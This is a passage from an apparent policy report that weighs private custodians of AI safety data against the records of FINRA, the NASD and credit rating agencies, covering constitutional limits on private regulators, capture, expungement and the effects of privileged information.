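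Thomas relies on the SRO's private board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Others see this insulation from officials as the defect. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents horsemen challenging the racing law, complains that no government official appointed the people who decide most cases and that none can remove them. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and therefore cannot serve as a model for AI. Morgan says that FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but that none of them took office by presidential appointment or another route the Constitution's Appointments Clause allows.

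The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about horseracing. It applied a test from a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, under which a corporation counts as part of the government if a special law created it, it pursues governmental objectives, and the government permanently keeps the right to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing Authority failed every part of the test. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress acted, and its own nominating committee picks the board. One challenger warned that Congress could then hand all executive power to a private company. The court replied that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this by requiring such a company to remain subordinate to an agency.

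That reply also limits what Thomas can expect from his board. The agency must make the final decision on binding rules, and the president can dismiss the agency's head. A president who disliked a proposed safety rule could therefore have it blocked, even if the board members' jobs were secure. Thomas would let the supervisor veto board candidates and approve the SRO's budget, which gives an administration more ways to apply pressure. He would also restrict the supervisor's edits to the SRO's assigned subjects and let courts review disputes. If these limits stopped the supervisor from overriding the SRO's policy choices, they would recreate the defect the Fifth Circuit found in 2022.

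A private board could still protect the people who produce findings. If one of them reported that a model can attack a power grid, the president could ignore the report but could not dismiss its author. This protection may be the most valuable part of independence for a custodian of safety data.

Government custodians also have some protection. Congress can still tell agencies what procedures to follow. It could require a commission to act by a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party, although this might slow or paralyze the commission. The Court also declined to define the limits of executive power, though it said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. An office that only received reports and analyzed them for Congress might fall outside that description, but this will remain uncertain until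 a court rules on such an office.

### Duties that private bodies escape

Even when a private body uses public power lawfully, many of the duties Congress has placed on agencies do not apply to it. FOIA covers agencies and corporations that the government owns or controls. FINRA is neither, so citizens cannot use the act to request its files. They can request copies held by the SEC, but exemptions protect much of what regulated firms supply. A later lawsuit over nuclear safety reports shows how far such protection can extend.

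The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them. Private bodies have no such duty of their own, but the FTC publishes the horseracing Authority's proposals for comment before deciding on them, and the SEC does much the same for FINRA. This protection covers rules, so it would not apply to a custodian's decision to warn one developer and not another.

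Securities SROs, unlike ordinary private companies, are immune from damages suits over what they do, or fail to do, as regulators. In 2007, for example, the Second Circuit held that investors could not recover damages from the New York Stock Exchange for failing to police firms that allegedly traded at their customers' expense. The judges noted that the SEC kept "formidable oversight power" to discipline the exchange. If courts extended this immunity to an AI SRO, people harmed by a flaw it carelessly missed would have to rely on the supervising agency to punish the SRO.

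| Control | Federal agency | SRO under a supervising agency | Voluntary custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Yes, with exemptions | Only for copies held by the agency | Only for copies held by an agency |
| Public comment on rules | Usually | Yes, where the agency publishes proposals | Only if the custodian invites it |
| Appointment and removal of leaders | By the president or other officials | Mostly private; the SEC can remove FINRA directors for cause | By its own board or members |
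| Review of decisions | By courts | By the agency, then courts | By courts, if it breaks a contract or a general law |
| Damages suits | Limited by the government's own immunity | Barred for regulatory acts of securities SROs | Possible, as with any private organization |

### The supervision dilemma

Legislators could add each of these controls by statute, but some lawyers doubt that a private regulator would then still be worth having. The Cato Institute argues that courts may strike down an arrangement if the agency supervises it too loosely to hold the private body accountable for its use of public power, but that tight supervision subjects the body to the approvals, appeals and delays it was supposed to avoid. Cato points to securities regulation, where Congress gradually expanded the SEC's control over private self-regulators.

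Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, accepts much of the case for private experts. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he writes that government has limited AI expertise and slow procedures, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the U.S. government. But he considers this case incomplete because self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers. In Morgan's view, tighter supervision would not solve the legal problem, because FINRA's staff would still lack proper appointments.

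The dilemma affects the three usual arguments for a private body differently. It weakens the argument from independence most, because any agency with the final decision now answers to the president. It may barely weaken the argument from expertise, since an SRO could keep paying engineers market salaries however closely an agency supervised it, though an agency without its own engineers might approve work it did not understand.

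How much agency approval would delay AI testing depends on what must be approved. The FTC has 60 days after publication to approve or reject a horseracing rule. That is twice the longest testing window in the June executive order on AI, and would be a serious delay if every new test needed a new rule. But an agency could approve a general duty to undergo testing and let the SRO update the technical methods as models improve. *Consumers' Research* suggests that the agency's approval can be quick and even routine, though faster and more routine approval leaves less opportunity to question the SRO.

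To avoid the dilemma, Cato proposes that private bodies research, test, audit and draft standards. Decisions that force a developer to disclose information, penalize it or keep its model off the market would stay with an agency or take effect only after prompt, independent review. Congress would set deadlines for that review and specify whether a developer could release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal.

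This separation of functions fits the case law well. It matches the *Alpine* ruling on expulsion and the FTC's rule on subpoenas, and it would meet most of Duncan's objections if Congress wrote it into the statute. It does less to limit the power that comes from holding information. An agency deciding whether to block a model would rely on the private tester's evidence, so a tester that left an alarming result out of its report could keep the agency from considering the question at all. To guard against that, the agency would need to see the underlying results and be able to repeat at least some of the tests, and a formal separation of functions does not ensure that it can do either.

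### Custodians that only hold information

A voluntary custodian avoids the dilemma because it compels nobody. The private nondelegation doctrine applies when the government gives a private body federal power or assigns it a governmental duty. An industry forum whose members agree to exchange findings has received neither. Sauer and colleagues argue that a private recommendation raises no constitutional concern even where a statute is involved. Cato treats voluntary test methods and nonbinding evaluations as constitutionally different from fines or blocked releases.

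Suppose the nonprofit that found a model able to break into a power grid warned the model's developer and three of its competitors but not the grid's operator. The nonprofit would not have fined or searched anyone or blocked a release, so nobody could say that it had used government power unlawfully. People who later lost electricity could sue for negligence, but they would probably have to show that the nonprofit owed them a duty to warn of the danger, which is difficult when someone else created the danger and the nonprofit only knew about it.

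The developer is in a stronger position. If the nonprofit signed a confidentiality agreement and then warned the operator without permission, the developer might sue for breach of contract. The nonprofit would have none of the immunity that protects a securities self-regulatory organization. The law may therefore give the nonprofit more reason to stay silent than to warn the operator.

State attorneys general can still investigate a charity that misuses its assets. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on inside an industry forum, which is why Thomas wants an exception for cooperation on safety. These laws guard against theft and price-fixing, but they give officials no general power to ask why a custodian told one party about a flaw and not another.

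One can defend this gap by comparing custodians to universities and newspapers, which also learn dangerous things and decide what to publish. Few people would want officials to supervise those decisions, and a custodian that nobody relies on may deserve the same freedom. The comparison weakens once officials or customers act on the custodian's findings. Even then, the doctrine would add little. If an agency formally adopted the custodian's conclusion, *Consumers' Research* indicates that the agency's approval would satisfy the doctrine, and if the custodian said nothing, a court would have no decision to review.

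The private nondelegation cases also mostly protect businesses that a private body regulates or charges. These businesses, joined by some states, complained that the body had too much power over them. Critics of private custody have in mind a citizen with the opposite complaint, who suspects that a custodian is too close to such businesses. None of these rulings gives that citizen a way to bring the complaint.

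## The record of FINRA and its predecessor

FINRA, the model for Thomas's proposed AI regulator, grew out of a body that began policing American stockbrokers in 1939. The two organizations have held much the same kinds of information an AI custodian would, including reports of misconduct, inspection findings and early signs of trouble.

### A regulator that brokers have to join

FINRA oversees broker-dealers, firms that trade stocks and bonds for customers or for themselves. Federal law requires nearly every firm that does this business with the public to join a national securities association, and FINRA is the only one. Members fund it, mainly through fees on their revenue, staff and trades. FINRA (2026) reports that it keeps fines out of its operating budget, so it does not need to punish firms to pay its staff.

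FINRA's board adopts rules, usually subject to the SEC's approval, and its staff enforce them. The staff can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If the staff bring charges, a panel, normally a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case. A broker who loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or bar people. Since the *Alpine* ruling, it may have to wait for SEC review before expelling a firm.

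These appeals protect the accused. A customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient with a broker has no right to appeal and can only complain to the SEC, which may decline to investigate.

AI evaluators are weaker because they depend on AI companies for access. FINRA does not have this problem, because a brokerage firm that dislikes it cannot take its fees to a competing regulator. The original design did not include this power over firms.

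### From voluntary to compulsory membership

In the 1930s dealers around the country traded many securities with one another "over the counter" rather than on an exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations to regulate that market under SEC oversight, and in 1939 they organized the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Joining was voluntary, but staying out was expensive because members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another.

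Supporters of this arrangement cited expertise and speed, as advocates of an AI self-regulator do, and pointed out that members could hold one another to ethical standards stricter than the law. But a 1963 study for Congress found that dealers were refusing to honor their quoted prices, sharing information about customers' trades and setting wide price margins in committee.

Congress tightened federal control in 1975. Until then, a new NASD rule took effect unless the SEC objected within a set time. The 1975 amendments required the SEC's approval for most rule changes and let the SEC rewrite the association's rules on its own initiative. They also let the SEC punish an SRO for failing to enforce its own rules or the securities laws.

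The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. Until 1983, firms could stay out of the NASD and be regulated directly by the SEC. Congress ended that option, and nearly all of those firms had to join. Congress had thus increased both the association's power over firms and the government's power over the association. The SEC's new powers still did not prevent the NASD's most serious failure.

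### What the NASD knew about Nasdaq

The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and was also its main regulator. Prices there came from market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors.

Share prices then moved in fractions of a dollar, usually eighths. In many Nasdaq stocks, market makers avoided the odd eighths, so a share might trade at $20¼ or $20½ but not at $20⅜. The narrowest spread was therefore a quarter of a dollar instead of an eighth. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 at the wider spread and $125 at the narrower one.

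On August 8, 1996, the SEC (1996) censured the NASD for failing to deal with this practice and others. Some market makers harassed or refused to trade with competitors who narrowed their spreads. Many reported their trades late or failed to trade at the prices they had quoted. A longer investigative report by the SEC (1996) described market makers who told one another about their customers' orders, sometimes naming the customer. Some also posted prices at which they did not intend to trade, to help another dealer.

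The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers, though investigators did not need to find one. The SEC made no findings against individual firms, and the NASD consented to the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of the findings in it.

The NASD had known about the pricing practice for years. At a meeting of its Trading Committee in June 1990, one member called it an "ethic" of the market, and others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls asking why. The committee decided this was a matter for a traders' association in New York. Two years later a senior NASD executive wrote a memorandum describing the missing odd-eighth quotes and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. It recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The memorandum went to the NASD's top managers, who did not open an investigation.

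In August 1993 *Forbes* reported on the complaining phone calls, and the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." But when the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz suggested in 1994 that market makers were tacitly colluding, the NASD publicly denied it and responded with research meant to discredit their study. It sometimes ran preliminary research to learn the likely results before hiring an outside economist. One contract let it block publication by paying the economist $1,000.

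This is close to what critics fear from a custodian of AI safety data. A private body was warned of harm to the public and kept quiet, even though its experts understood the warning. But the NASD did not control the underlying evidence. Outsiders could see the prices, so Christie and Schultz did not need the 1992 memorandum to notice that odd eighths were missing. The practice could have lasted much longer if no one outside the NASD had been able to see the prices.

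### How market makers influenced enforcement

Market makers exerted this influence mainly through committees. District committees, filled mostly by people from member firms, decided whether the NASD's staff could bring charges, judged the resulting cases and chose which firms to admit. Most of Nasdaq's board also came from market-making firms. Investors and other kinds of brokers had far less representation.

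Their influence affected which rules the NASD enforced. Market makers complained that some firms were exploiting Nasdaq's automatic system for executing small orders. The NASD published a telephone number for reporting violations, inspected suspected firms in special sweeps and devoted substantial staff to the cases. But if a market maker refused to trade at its quoted price, the trader had to file a written complaint and might wait months for a decision. Even if the complaint succeeded, the market maker received only a letter of caution or a relatively small penalty, and the trader still did not get the trade.

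The SEC objected to the imbalance in enforcement and took no position on whether the small-order firms had broken the rules. It also found that the NASD had made some membership applicants meet requirements that were not in its rules. The association was lenient toward market makers while using its considerable powers against some of their competitors, so capture by one group of firms could feel like domination to another.

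The government eventually broke this pattern with powers that journalists and economists lacked. SEC staff subpoenaed and reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls on traders' telephone lines, and took testimony from NASD officers. The SEC acknowledged that it too was responsible for overseeing the market. It had been able to discipline the NASD since 1975, but it opened its formal inquiry only in the fall of 1994, after the economists' study, private lawsuits and press reports.

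### The fourteen undertakings

The SEC did not fine the NASD, because the association had committed $100 million to better surveillance and more staff over about five years. But it required 14 changes, which fall into five groups.

| Subject | Number | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and auditing | 4 | Public and non-industry members in at least half the seats on the board and major committees; a separate regulatory subsidiary; an independent internal audit staff; an outside consultant to report on progress |
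| Discipline | 2 | Professional hearing officers; staff with sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute |
| Access | 1 | Uniform standards for admitting firms and letting them make markets |
| Surveillance | 4 | An audit trail of orders and trades; closer checks on order handling, trade reporting and quoted prices |
| Competition | 3 | A ban on coordinated quotes and on retaliation; action against anticompetitive pricing; repeal or revision of a rule that discouraged narrower spreads |

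The board had to have at least 50 percent "public and non-industry" members, which is a weaker requirement than a majority of public members. A non-industry member was not necessarily a public one and could be an executive of a company whose shares traded on Nasdaq. A plan the NASD had proposed a month earlier, described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996), required a non-industry majority but allowed as few as two public governors.

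The consultant's final audit criticized the NASD for counting outside directors of brokerage firms as public members, although the SEC had said in 1997 that they belonged in the industry category. If no one had checked these classifications, the board could have filled its quota of public members with people who owed duties to the firms the NASD regulated.

The rules on staff probably did more than the quota to change daily enforcement. Until 1996, a committee of brokers could stop a case before it began. Afterward, the decision to bring a case belonged to employees whose jobs did not depend on the firm under investigation.

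### BrokerCheck and the records it loses

FINRA also keeps records on individual brokers. Brokers and their firms must report customer complaints, settlements, regulatory penalties and certain dismissals to a database that FINRA runs and shares with state regulators. Much of this information appears on BrokerCheck, a free website where investors can look up a broker by name.

These records help identify advisers who are more likely to commit misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used them to follow all of the roughly 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted entries that suggested wrongdoing, such as settled customer disputes and regulatory sanctions, and left out complaints that were pending or had ended without a payment. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and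 roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Employers only partly acted on this information. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, but 44 percent of those found new work in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms whose other employees had worse records.

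The study cannot show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because nobody can observe the same industry without FINRA. It does show that publishing a warning has limits. Investors could look up an adviser's past for free, but many evidently did not, or did not understand what they found. FINRA's weakness here was that other people did little with its data. Since 2022, it has been able to make firms with unusually many misconduct records set money aside or accept other restrictions, so those records can have consequences even if customers never read them.

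Some warnings disappear, however. A broker can ask arbitrators to expunge a customer's complaint if, for example, the claim is false or the broker had nothing to do with the events. If the arbitrators agree and a court confirms their decision, the complaint comes off both BrokerCheck and the regulators' database. The customer has often settled before the hearing and has little reason to attend, so the arbitrators may hear only the broker's side.

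In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) collected more than 6,600 expungement requests from 2007 to 2016. Arbitrators granted most of those they decided. Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later.

That comparison does not prove that the deleted complaints were true. A broker who sells risky products to inexperienced clients may attract both baseless and sound complaints, so even a false complaint could help predict a later true one. Fairness to the broker may still justify removing a false complaint. But FINRA described expungement as an extraordinary remedy. A process that granted most requests, and granted them to brokers with an above-average risk of new misconduct, did not serve investors well.

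FINRA tried to change the expungement process but withdrew its first proposal in May 2021 after SEC staff raised concerns. A stricter version the next year created a special roster of arbitrators and let state regulators take part in hearings, according to InvestmentNews' *Revised Finra expungement proposal gains support of previous critics* (2022). State regulators welcomed their new role but said the plan tightened the rules without overhauling the system, as InvestmentNews' *State regulators say Finra expungement reform falls short* reported. The SEC approved the plan in April 2023. If the customer's case has settled, three arbitrators from the special roster must now agree unanimously before a complaint can be expunged, and brokers must meet deadlines for requesting expungement.

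Outside researchers could help expose this problem because FINRA publishes both broker records and arbitration awards. They could compare what FINRA deleted with what happened next.

### A database of every trade

The audit trail the SEC ordered in 1996 covered only Nasdaq. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes, and officials needed months to reconstruct what had happened. The SEC decided it needed one record for all markets, and in 2012 it ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that tracks orders for American stocks and options from the first instruction to the final trade. These SROs jointly own the database, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it.

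One objection is that the database amounts to mass surveillance, because it covers millions of investors who are not suspected of wrongdoing. In a 2024 lawsuit, opponents argued that Congress had never authorized the database and that it violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A breach could also reveal investors' holdings and trading strategies. In February 2025 the SEC said that brokers no longer had to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

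FINRA had met similar resistance before. When it proposed its own system for collecting data on customer accounts, a commentary from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, objected that a regulator few Americans had heard of would monitor everyone's investments. FINRA later shelved the plan. This is evidence that FINRA can't do whatever it likes with brokers' data, although the public could oppose the system only because FINRA had announced it beforehand.

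The other main objection is to the database's cost, which grew to several times the SEC's original annual estimate. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split this cost, trade by trade, among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or other SRO involved, but it let the SROs pass their share on to brokers. Brokers could therefore end up paying the full cost, although they had no vote on the committee that ran the database.

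A trade group and Citadel Securities, a large market maker, challenged the formula, and in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals threw it out. The judges held that the SEC had not adequately justified letting the SROs shift the whole cost to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The court did not decide whether the database itself was lawful.

The CAT is the closest thing in this history to an absorbed custodian. Private bodies own it, but the SEC ordered them to build it and can search it. The SEC gained a very large investigative tool without asking Congress for the money to build it. But because the SEC was involved, the brokers had an official decision to challenge in court. If the SROs had set up the database and its fees by private contract, the case would have been much harder to bring.

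In a June 2026 letter, FINRA (2026), one of the database's operators, told the SEC that the CAT supports market integrity and benefits investors, but that its governance, funding and design needed improvement. Newsfile (2026) reported that on November 20 the SEC proposed changes to the governance and funding.

### The 2026 request for an industry majority

The record of FINRA and the NASD contains stronger evidence of capture than of the other three failures a custodian can suffer. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to loosen one of the safeguards against capture.

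FINRA's board now has 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Ten seats go to the industry, one to the chief executive, and the rest to public governors. FINRA wants to reduce the board to 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public governors, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

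| Board | Industry seats | Public or non-industry seats |
|---|---|---|
| NASD before April 1996 | Majority | Minority |
| Minimum under the 1996 order | Up to half | At least half |
| FINRA now | 10 | 11 to 14 |
| Proposed, with 13 members | 7 | 5 |
| Proposed, with 20 members | 10 | 9 |

The chief executive holds one seat on each of the FINRA boards. Public governors would fill between 41.7 and 47.4 percent of the other seats, below the 50 percent required by the 1996 order, so FINRA has applied separately for relief from that requirement. FINRA would keep a public majority and a public chair on the audit committee, but would let governors serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

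FINRA mainly argues that the conditions of 1996 no longer exist. It gave up Nasdaq in 2006, so it no longer regulates a stock market that it also wants to succeed commercially. Its professional staff decide whom to charge, independent adjudicators hear the cases, and the SEC supervises all of it. FINRA also says that a smaller board with more industry members would work more efficiently, represent a wider range of firms and bring in more expertise. Robert Cook, its chief executive, had earlier called for "more industry voice" at an event covered in InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*.

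The sale of Nasdaq is a strong point in FINRA's favor. In 1990 the NASD treated wide spreads as a problem for its competition with the New York Stock Exchange when it should have treated them as possible misconduct, and FINRA no longer has that motive. But the SEC also blamed the influence that market makers had gained by running the association's boards and committees, and selling Nasdaq did not prevent them from gaining influence that way.

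The point about professional staff is also good, though it depends partly on the board. The 1996 order insulated the staff from everyone except the boards that still supervise them. An industry majority on a board could not veto a particular case without breaking the order, but it could cut the budget for some kinds of case or choose a chief executive who gave them less attention.

FINRA's committees may matter as much as its board. Its proposal would allow industry majorities on several of them, including the nominating committee. FINRA says the board currently appoints public governors from that committee's candidates. If that method stayed in place, industry representatives could control both the nomination and the appointment of the people who are supposed to balance them.

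The industry is represented on FINRA's board today. Governors listed by FINRA have included executives of J.P. Morgan Chase, Merrill and the trading app Robinhood. Randall (2026), in *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*, reported in July that the board's chair, Scott Curtis, was chief operating officer at the brokerage Raymond James.

Some critics had already asked for reform in the opposite direction. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, told Congress in written testimony that it supported the concept of self-regulation (PIABA, 2024). But in April 2026 it asked Congress to require a smaller FINRA board with a public majority, and to have public officials appoint the members (PIABA, 2026). It quoted former SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who had said that FINRA is not subject to the controls that make government regulators answer to Congress,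 the president and the public.

PIABA's members earn their living by suing brokers, so they have an interest in stricter oversight, but their point about appointment is still serious. No voter or elected official currently chooses even the public governors, so a majority of public governors reduces the industry's control without giving the public any.

FINRA filed the proposal on November 2, and the SEC gave notice of it on November 10. Both the proposal and the application for relief were still pending in late November. FINRA's need to ask for approval is a form of accountability, since a voluntary AI forum could change its board without asking anyone.

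### How much the SEC's supervision can do

Defenders of self-regulation rely heavily on the SEC's supervision to make their case, and its record partly supports them. The SEC forced the NASD to reorganize in 1996, and its staff's concerns led FINRA to withdraw a flawed expungement rule in 2021. But the supervision has been uneven. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had examined FINRA's regulatory programs but paid little attention to its governance or executive pay. The last comprehensive public review of self-regulation in securities dates from 2004.

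The final decision on FINRA's rules can also rest with a single SEC commissioner. According to the SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement*, the SEC changed its rules in 2026 so that one commissioner can decide a matter if all the others are disqualified from it. One commissioner could already act alone if no others were in office.

Direct government regulation can fail too, as it did in the case of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq. His investment fraud collapsed in December 2008, when clients' statements showed roughly $65 billion that did not exist. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. Some were detailed, and one analyst, Harry Markopolos, had warned the agency repeatedly. SEC staff examined and investigated Madoff's business several times but never checked with an independent party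 whether he was making the trades he claimed.

FINRA and the NASD missed the fraud too. They had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage firm but had no authority over investment advice, the business where he was committing the fraud. A review that FINRA's board commissioned concluded that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. The case shows that a government agency can hold strong warnings for years and fail to act on them, much as the NASD did with its 1992 memorandum. It does not show that a private regulator would have done better.

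The SEC and FINRA faced different scrutiny afterward. Congress questioned SEC officials in public, and the SEC's inspector general published a report of more than 400 pages that traced what individual employees had known and done. The SEC disciplined eight employees but fired none of them. FINRA, which has no statutory inspector general, also published its review, but its own board had chosen the reviewers and set the scope.

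## Statistical studies of credit rating agencies

The evidence about FINRA comes mostly from a few investigations and the documents they uncovered, but economists can study credit rating agencies statistically. The agencies have published many thousands of ratings, and anyone can check which borrowers later defaulted. The US government also changed the agencies' legal role and their access to confidential information on known dates, so researchers can compare ratings from before and after each change.

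### From private opinion to legal requirement

In 1909 John Moody published a book of letter grades for railroad bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. No law required anyone to consult it, and public information explained most of the grades. But Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it. An outside opinion can gain influence without private information or legal backing if enough people trust it.

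Credit ratings gained legal backing later. According to *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014), regulators in 1931 made banks record lower-rated bonds at their current market value. In 1936 the Treasury Department barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" judged speculative. Investors now call a bond "investment grade" if Moody's rates it Baa or higher or Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates it BBB or higher.

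On June 26, 1975, the SEC tied how much capital broker-dealers had to hold to the ratings of the bonds they owned. A firm could have set up its own agency to inflate its bonds' ratings, so the SEC counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It gave that status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch without publishing specific criteria. Over the next 25 years it admitted only four more agencies, and all four merged into the original three.

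The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies had come to sell a "regulatory license". Some banks, insurers and pension funds are barred from buying bonds without a high rating, or must hold more capital if they do. A company will therefore pay for a good rating even if the rating gives investors no new information. Official recognition of the agencies strengthened two of the four conditions under which holding information becomes power, because investors had to rely on the agencies and could not easily turn to anyone else.

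The SEC's decision to recognize a Canadian agency, DBRS, in February 2003 offers a good test of Partnoy's argument. *When did the stock market start to react less to downgrades* (Marandola and Mossucca, 2016) reports a finding by the economists Kisgen and Strahan that borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS rated more favorably than the other agencies did, but did not rise for companies it rated less favorably. If investors had only begun to respect DBRS's judgment more, its unfavorable ratings should have raised borrowing costs. The pattern makes more sense if the SEC's recognition gave companies another rating that they could use to satisfy the rules.

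### Privileged information and stock prices

*Informational effects of regulation FD* (Jorion, Liu and Shi, 2005) provides the closest test of whether exclusive information makes a private body influential. In October 2000, the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure banned companies from giving confidential information to favored analysts and investors. Companies could still share it with rating agencies if the agencies published the resulting ratings. The rule gave the agencies no new information, but it made what they had more exclusive by cutting off other analysts.

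Jorion and colleagues used an event study, which measures how a company's stock moves around an announcement compared with the market. If the stock falls 5 percent over three days while the market falls 1 percent, the "abnormal return" is about −4 percent. The researchers found that rating changes moved stock prices much more once the agencies had privileged access.

The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, removed the agencies' exemption in October 2010. *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* (Ederington, Goh and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,643 S&P rating changes between February 2008 and June 2013, excluding any that coincided with other important company news. It also examines "credit watch" notices, in which S&P warns that it may soon change a rating. The table combines its results with the figures for Jorion and colleagues' study in *Wealth Effects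 of Bond Rating Announcements* (Zabolotnyuk, 2018), a statistical review of 53 studies.

| Change in the rules | Announcement | Abnormal return before | Abnormal return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000: other analysts lose access, agencies keep it | Downgrade, stock | −4.57% | −6.93% |
| 2000 | Upgrade, stock | −0.11% (not significant) | +1.42% |
| 2010: agencies lose their exemption | Downgrade, stock | −2.26% | −0.52% (not significant) |
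| 2010 | Negative credit watch, stock | −3.81% | −0.18% (not significant) |
| 2010 | Downgrade, typical bond | about −0.54% | about −0.41% |

After 2010, downgrades no longer moved stock prices noticeably, but they still moved bond prices. If ratings mattered only because agencies had private information, both reactions should have faded. Ederington and colleagues attribute the difference to regulations that rely on ratings, which restrict who may own a low-rated bond but not who may own the company's stock. Bond prices moved most when a rating crossed the line between investment grade and speculative grade, where many of these regulations apply. An agency could therefore lose its informational advantage and still keep the influence that came from regulation.

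Both comparisons are imperfect. Jorion and colleagues' sample ran from 1998 to 2002, so the later part included a long fall in the stock market and the collapse of Enron, when investors may have reacted more strongly to any bad news. Ederington and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their "before" period includes the worst of the financial crisis. Jorion and colleagues' figures in the table also probably include downgrades that coincided with other company news. Zabolotnyuk gives an average abnormal return of −4.05 percent for 1,350 of their downgrades across both periods. This is a smaller fall than either figure in the table, apparently because that sample leaves out downgrades that coincided with other news.

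Chakravarty, Chiyachantana and Lee (2008), in *Does the Early Bird Get the Worm?*, found that stock reactions to Moody's credit watch notices also changed significantly after the 2000 rule. But companies' stocks had already lost almost a fifth of their value before Moody's put them on negative watch, so investors had learned much of the bad news elsewhere. In the bond market, Poon and Evans (2013), in *Regulation Fair Disclosure's Effect on the Information Content of Bond Rating Changes*, found no general increase in the response to rating changes after 2000, and the response to downgrades weakened for the smallest companies.

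Marandola and Mossucca studied 657 companies and found that stock reactions to downgrades shrank after January 2003, more than seven years before the agencies lost their exemption. The agencies had failed to foresee the defaults of Enron and WorldCom, and an SEC report that month raised concerns about their conflicts of interest and lack of competition. Investors could also increasingly consult the prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, but the growth of that market did not fully explain the weaker reactions. Privileged access evidently gives an organization less influence when people doubt its judgment or have another source of information.

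Stock prices reacted more strongly to ratings when the agencies' information became more exclusive and less strongly when their exemption ended, which is fairly good evidence that exclusive information gives its holder influence. Price reactions measure how much other people rely on an agency's ratings, but they cannot show whether the agency used that influence for its own benefit. The agencies also had to publish their ratings to qualify for the exemption, so none of these studies measured the discretion that a custodian of AI safety data would have if it were allowed to stay silent.

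The end of the exemption also provides evidence about the agencies' dependence on companies for information. The agencies maintained that companies could still tell them secrets under their confidentiality agreements. Ali, Li and Kyung tested that claim using ratings from 2006 to 2014 (*How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). They found that after the exemption ended, agencies became more likely to downgrade a company in the days just after it announced its earnings. They infer that managers had begun to keep bad news from the agencies until it became public. Managers could use the legal uncertainty as an excuse, and the agencies had little reason to press paying customers. A developer could similarly withhold its least flattering results from an AI evaluator that had no right to see its data.

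### Legal reliance and inflated ratings

Behr and colleagues tested whether the SEC's 1975 decision lowered the quality of Moody's ratings. They compared bonds that Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 with bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and counted defaults through 1987. If Moody's had kept its standards, bonds with the same grade should have defaulted about equally often in both groups.

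The later bonds' default rate was 4.28 percentage points higher than the earlier group's 2.18 percent before the researchers adjusted for the bonds' grades. The gap narrowed somewhat after that adjustment. When the researchers counted defaults over ten years for each group, the gap was between 5.31 and 5.84 points. The version they published in 2018, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, reports that companies first rated Baa after the decision were 19 percent more likely to fall to speculative grade later.

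The two groups may not be comparable, because the earlier one included old bonds that had already survived for years, while the later one consisted of new issues. When Behr and colleagues limited the earlier group to bonds that Moody's had rated for the first time, or rerated, since December 1971, the gap shrank to 2.83 points. That is probably the fairer estimate, and it is still large for bonds that so rarely defaulted. When they repeated the comparison using other dates for the SEC's action, they found no similar gap.

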